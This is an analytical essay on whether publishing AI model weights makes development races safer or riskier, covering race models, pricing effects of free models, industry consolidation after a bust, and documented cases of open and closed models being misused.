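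Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom is mostly concerned with openness that leaves something to win. In the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the prize gap (as a fraction of the winner's prize). With a lead of 0.2 and a gap of 0.8, safety is 0.25. If openness cuts the lead to 0.05 and the gap to 0.4, safety falls to 0.125. If it cuts the lead to 0.05 and the gap to 0.1, safety rises to 0.5. Openness makes this race safer only if it reduces the gap by a larger proportion than the lead. A company that publishes most of its work but keeps the last, most profitable step secret would probably reduce the lead by a larger proportion than the gap, making the race less safe.

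### When rivals know how close they are

Releasing a model also tells rivals how capable its developer is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Their model has two states competing to build a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI. Each has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, which slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is:

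e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. When m is low, luck matters more than a small lead. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

If both states know each other's capabilities, they may compete less because they find they are far apart, or cut safety to get in front because they find they are nearly level. The second effect is stronger in a very decisive race, where a small sacrifice of safety can determine who wins. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains a state little, and openness about capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does. In one illustration with bitter rivals, the safer option switches between openness and secrecy when m is about 6.

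Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build more. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 publicly showed how close the two countries were, and the United States sped up its programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it, since the two programmes differed in many other ways and nobody measured how much risk each side took.

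An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies the same reasoning more directly to AI. It suggests that the race will be more decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knows which methods will work. The commercial race does not look very decisive now, because the best model changes every few months and the runners-up keep many customers. It could become decisive if the first developer to automate its research pulled away from the rest. In that case, disclosure would be safer now than in the final stage, which fits Bostrom's suggestion about starting open.

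A developer can publish test results and keep the weights private, which shows everyone how far ahead it is without reducing its lead. If it publishes the weights, its rivals become more capable and the lead shrinks. Disclosure helps in this model partly because some rivals learn that they are far behind, so the result supports publishing test results more than publishing weights.

In another version of the model, the loser's safety matters too. This version may describe open models better, because openness lets many developers build and use a dangerous system. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and losing is 90% as bad as a disaster, each state chooses 45% less safety if both states' safety matters equally than if only the winner's does. Each bears the full burden of its own precautions, but its rival may cause a disaster anyway.

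Narrowing the gap between rivals can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind avoids using a risky technology until it catches up. Helping it catch up would then add to the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap increases the risk if the rivals are very hostile. A leader's margin may therefore provide less safety against a bitter enemy than against a commercial competitor.

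### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also share some of its technology on condition that a rival stays out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses such a bargain between two states and compares it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries agree not to build weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

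In one model of an AI race between two states, research produces useful discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches a transformative form of AI and wins a lasting advantage. The states can strike a bargain in which the one that is behind stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both start racing again.

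Paying the other state to stop would not work as well. The leader would keep advancing until its rival could no longer catch up, and then would have no reason to continue paying. The rival would foresee this and refuse the money. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to remain a threat, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

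The size of the gap matters, though. In one of their examples, both sides accept the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, its rival would rather race. If it is three or more ahead, it sees too little threat from its rival to share anything. When ordinary AI advances are less valuable, a large gap can prevent a race, because a state that is far behind has little reason to do research.

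The nuclear treaty suggests that such bargains can last. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. But some of the others relied on an ally's weapons for protection, so civilian technology was only part of the reason they didn't build their own. Critics also worry that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

The bargain would be harder to arrange between AI companies. In the model, no gap, however small or large, prevents a race if ordinary advances are too valuable compared with the risks. Anthropic alone now takes in $17 billion a quarter, so a developer would have to give up a great deal to stop research. Competition authorities might also object if one company gave another its technology in return for a promise to stop competing.

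The leader can't offer an open release in exchange for promises from its rivals, because they get the model whether or not they promise anything. It could threaten to keep its next model closed, but this would also punish everyone who had kept their promises. A private licence would let the leader share with a particular rival and stop sharing if that rival broke the agreement.

### The price ceiling set by free models

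A free model limits what a closed developer can charge. Customers will pay at most the cost of running the free model plus whatever the closed model's better quality is worth to them. Suppose a job is worth $10 to a customer when the closed model does it and $9 when the free one does. Each model costs $1 to run, and competing hosts sell the free model at that cost. Using the free model leaves the customer $8 better off, so the closed developer can charge at most $2.

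Without a free model, if competition among closed developers held the price to $4, the developer's margin would be $3 per job. The free model cuts that margin to $1. On two billion jobs, gross profit falls from $6 billion to $2 billion, so a developer that needed $5 billion to train its next model could no longer pay for it from its gross profit.

Lower prices let more people and companies use AI, and some will use it for jobs that were not worth paying $4 for. Bostrom notes that free software tends to benefit technically skilled users most, although others gain from products that skilled people build with it. Hosting services also widen access, since they let a small company use an open model without owning chips.

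Losing profit doesn't necessarily stop progress. Bostrom lists several reasons to do research even without a lasting monopoly on the results. Doing research helps a company understand other people's discoveries, and it can profit from its own before rivals copy them. It may also own something that the research makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a technique that opens up its own deposits. Researchers also want to publish because it improves their reputations. These incentives supported much of AI research in 2017, but they are probably not enough to fund training runs that cost billions of dollars.

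Bostrom also weighs slower progress against wider use. If openness slowed research only a little, customers could still be better off because they would have cheap access to existing technology. A large slowdown would probably leave them worse off, especially over a long period. People who worry about a dangerous race might welcome the slowdown.

Free models could also make it less profitable to be second. If a second closed developer's model is worth $9.20 for the same job, and the leader charges $4 when there is no free model, the second developer can charge $3.20.

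| | Leader's margin per job | Second developer's margin per job | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | $3.00 | $2.20 | $0.80 |
| Free model worth $9 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.80 |

The free model lowers each developer's profit by $2 per job, so the leader still earns 80 cents more per job than the second developer. But the second developer has lost most of its profit, because its model is only slightly better than the free one. If there were two such runners-up, the share of the three developers' profit that depends on coming first would rise from 11% to 57%. In Gan's model, a larger share makes developers race faster. These numbers are invented, but they show why open models could reduce the whole industry's profits and still make closed developers more desperate to lead.

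### Where the profit goes

Customers do not always keep the money that developers lose. When AI becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which takes more chips. If chip makers and cloud companies cannot expand quickly, they can raise their prices. In the first example, scarcity could raise the cost of running either model from $1 to $3.

| | Price of closed model | Running cost | Developer's margin | Customer's gain |
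|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | $4 | $1 | $3 | $6 |
| Free model | $2 | $1 | $1 | $8 |
| Free model, scarce chips | $4 | $3 | $1 | $6 |

In the last row, the customer is no better off than before anyone released a free model. The $2 the developer lost now goes to the owners of chips and data centres. If they later expand, or new suppliers enter, customers will get the benefit.

AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to profit from AI because it increases demand for their cloud services. They can also afford short-term losses while they look for products that sell. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* similarly predicts that profits will pass from model developers to the owners of infrastructure.

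In the 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made the related argument that even the most open models left people dependent on a few large companies for the computing power needed to build AI or run it on a large scale. Companies could also use openness to their advantage. Meta and Google, for example, had created free programming tools that many AI researchers used, which made it easier for the two companies to fit outside work into their products.

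The critique was written before DeepSeek and other Chinese developers published models close to the frontier, and it now seems too pessimistic about who can build such models. Its view of computing power is better supported. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two thirds of the computing power used for AI.

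Some of the profit may go to companies that control access to customers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how large technology companies benefited from the internet's open standards and then built closed services on top of them. Something similar could happen with AI if a company that controls a popular phone or office program can choose among free models. It would not have to pay much for the model, and its customers might never know which one they were using.

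Bostrom expected computing power to matter more if everyone had the same algorithms. He thought this would give more influence to governments and people who were already wealthy, and less to a small group that happened to make a breakthrough. But if the last step were a single new idea, anyone could add it to the published work, and a small group would have a better chance of winning the race. Openness therefore protects against a monopoly based on secret methods much more than against one based on chips.

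### Consolidation after a bust

Free models lower developers' profits, which makes it harder for developers to pay for the computing they have already ordered. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion a year for data centres and expects a gross profit of $25 billion. If free models cut that profit to $10 billion, the developer has to borrow, find new investors or sell itself. A large cloud company with profits from other businesses could survive the same loss and buy the developer cheaply.

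In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warned in November that an AI bust like past railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Many American railways went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1893, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into larger systems, which left the still-useful track under the control of fewer owners.

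In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares the AI boom with the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Investors could suffer huge losses, while utilities and infrastructure funds, rather than AI companies, buy the assets cheaply and use them to support the next phase of growth. If these buyers rented out the data centres to all developers on similar terms, a bust might make it cheaper to enter the market. But chips become outdated faster than railway track or fibre, so this opportunity would not last as long.

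Published weights would survive a bust. A large company that bought a failed developer could withdraw its closed models or raise their price, but it could not do this with open models that people had already downloaded. Princeton CITP suggests that research on open-weight models could become a useful "stranded asset", something that outlives its investors' losses and supports later innovation, if regulation allows it.

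This protection is limited because an old model soon falls behind. Someone would still have to pay for the next one, and after a bust the companies best able to pay might be the ones that had just bought their rivals. Regulators who want to preserve competition would therefore need to look at purchases of chips, staff and computing contracts as well as mergers between model developers.

### Openness and dangerous models

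Competition from free models is a good reason to publish weights, but publishing them also gives the model to people who want to do harm. They can run it without its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

The number of people with access matters most when a single attacker could do enormous damage. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with a model. The yearly chance of a disaster is then about 0.1% if a thousand screened customers have access, and about 63% if a million people do. Bostrom makes the same point about any technology that makes attack easy and defence difficult. Releasing a model to more people will not protect them if no practical defence exists.

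For most harms, defence is possible and attackers have alternatives. Hospitals, banks and small software companies can use an open model to look for security weaknesses without sending private information to an outside company. Independent researchers can examine the weights and check the developer's safety claims. If an equally capable model is already free, keeping another one secret does little to stop an attacker. Supporters of openness also argue that a few companies or governments could abuse advanced AI if nobody else had it, and that secrecy increases this danger.

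People have already misused open models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using freely available image models to make sexual images of children. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, and linked the malware to a Russian state hacking group.

Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse either. In November 2025, Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. But Anthropic could see the activity, ban the accounts and warn the targets. The developer of an open model could not have done any of this if the attackers had run the model on their own machines.

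These cases show that the harm is real but not how much of it comes from openness, because nobody can count private uses of a downloaded model the way developers of closed models can count the accounts they ban. The known harms are also serious but far smaller than the disasters Bostrom had in mind, so they provide little evidence on whether it would be safe to publish a model that could help someone cause such a disaster.

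Withholding a dangerous model mainly delays public access to similar abilities. Open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by about four to seven months, so a leader that keeps its weights secret may delay free access by about that long. Defenders can use those months to repair software if they know what to look for. The delay could be very valuable for a weakness that takes two months to fix, but it would hardly help if protection takes ten years to build, unless the developers of open models also held back.

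The leading developer could lengthen the delay before free models match its own by not selling its model to the public, because followers could not then train on the model's answers. It would lose sales by doing this, whereas keeping the weights secret usually protects sales. It could still give trusted defenders access and publish its test results, as long as they did not help attackers. Governments and other developers would then know what abilities to expect in free models a few months later.
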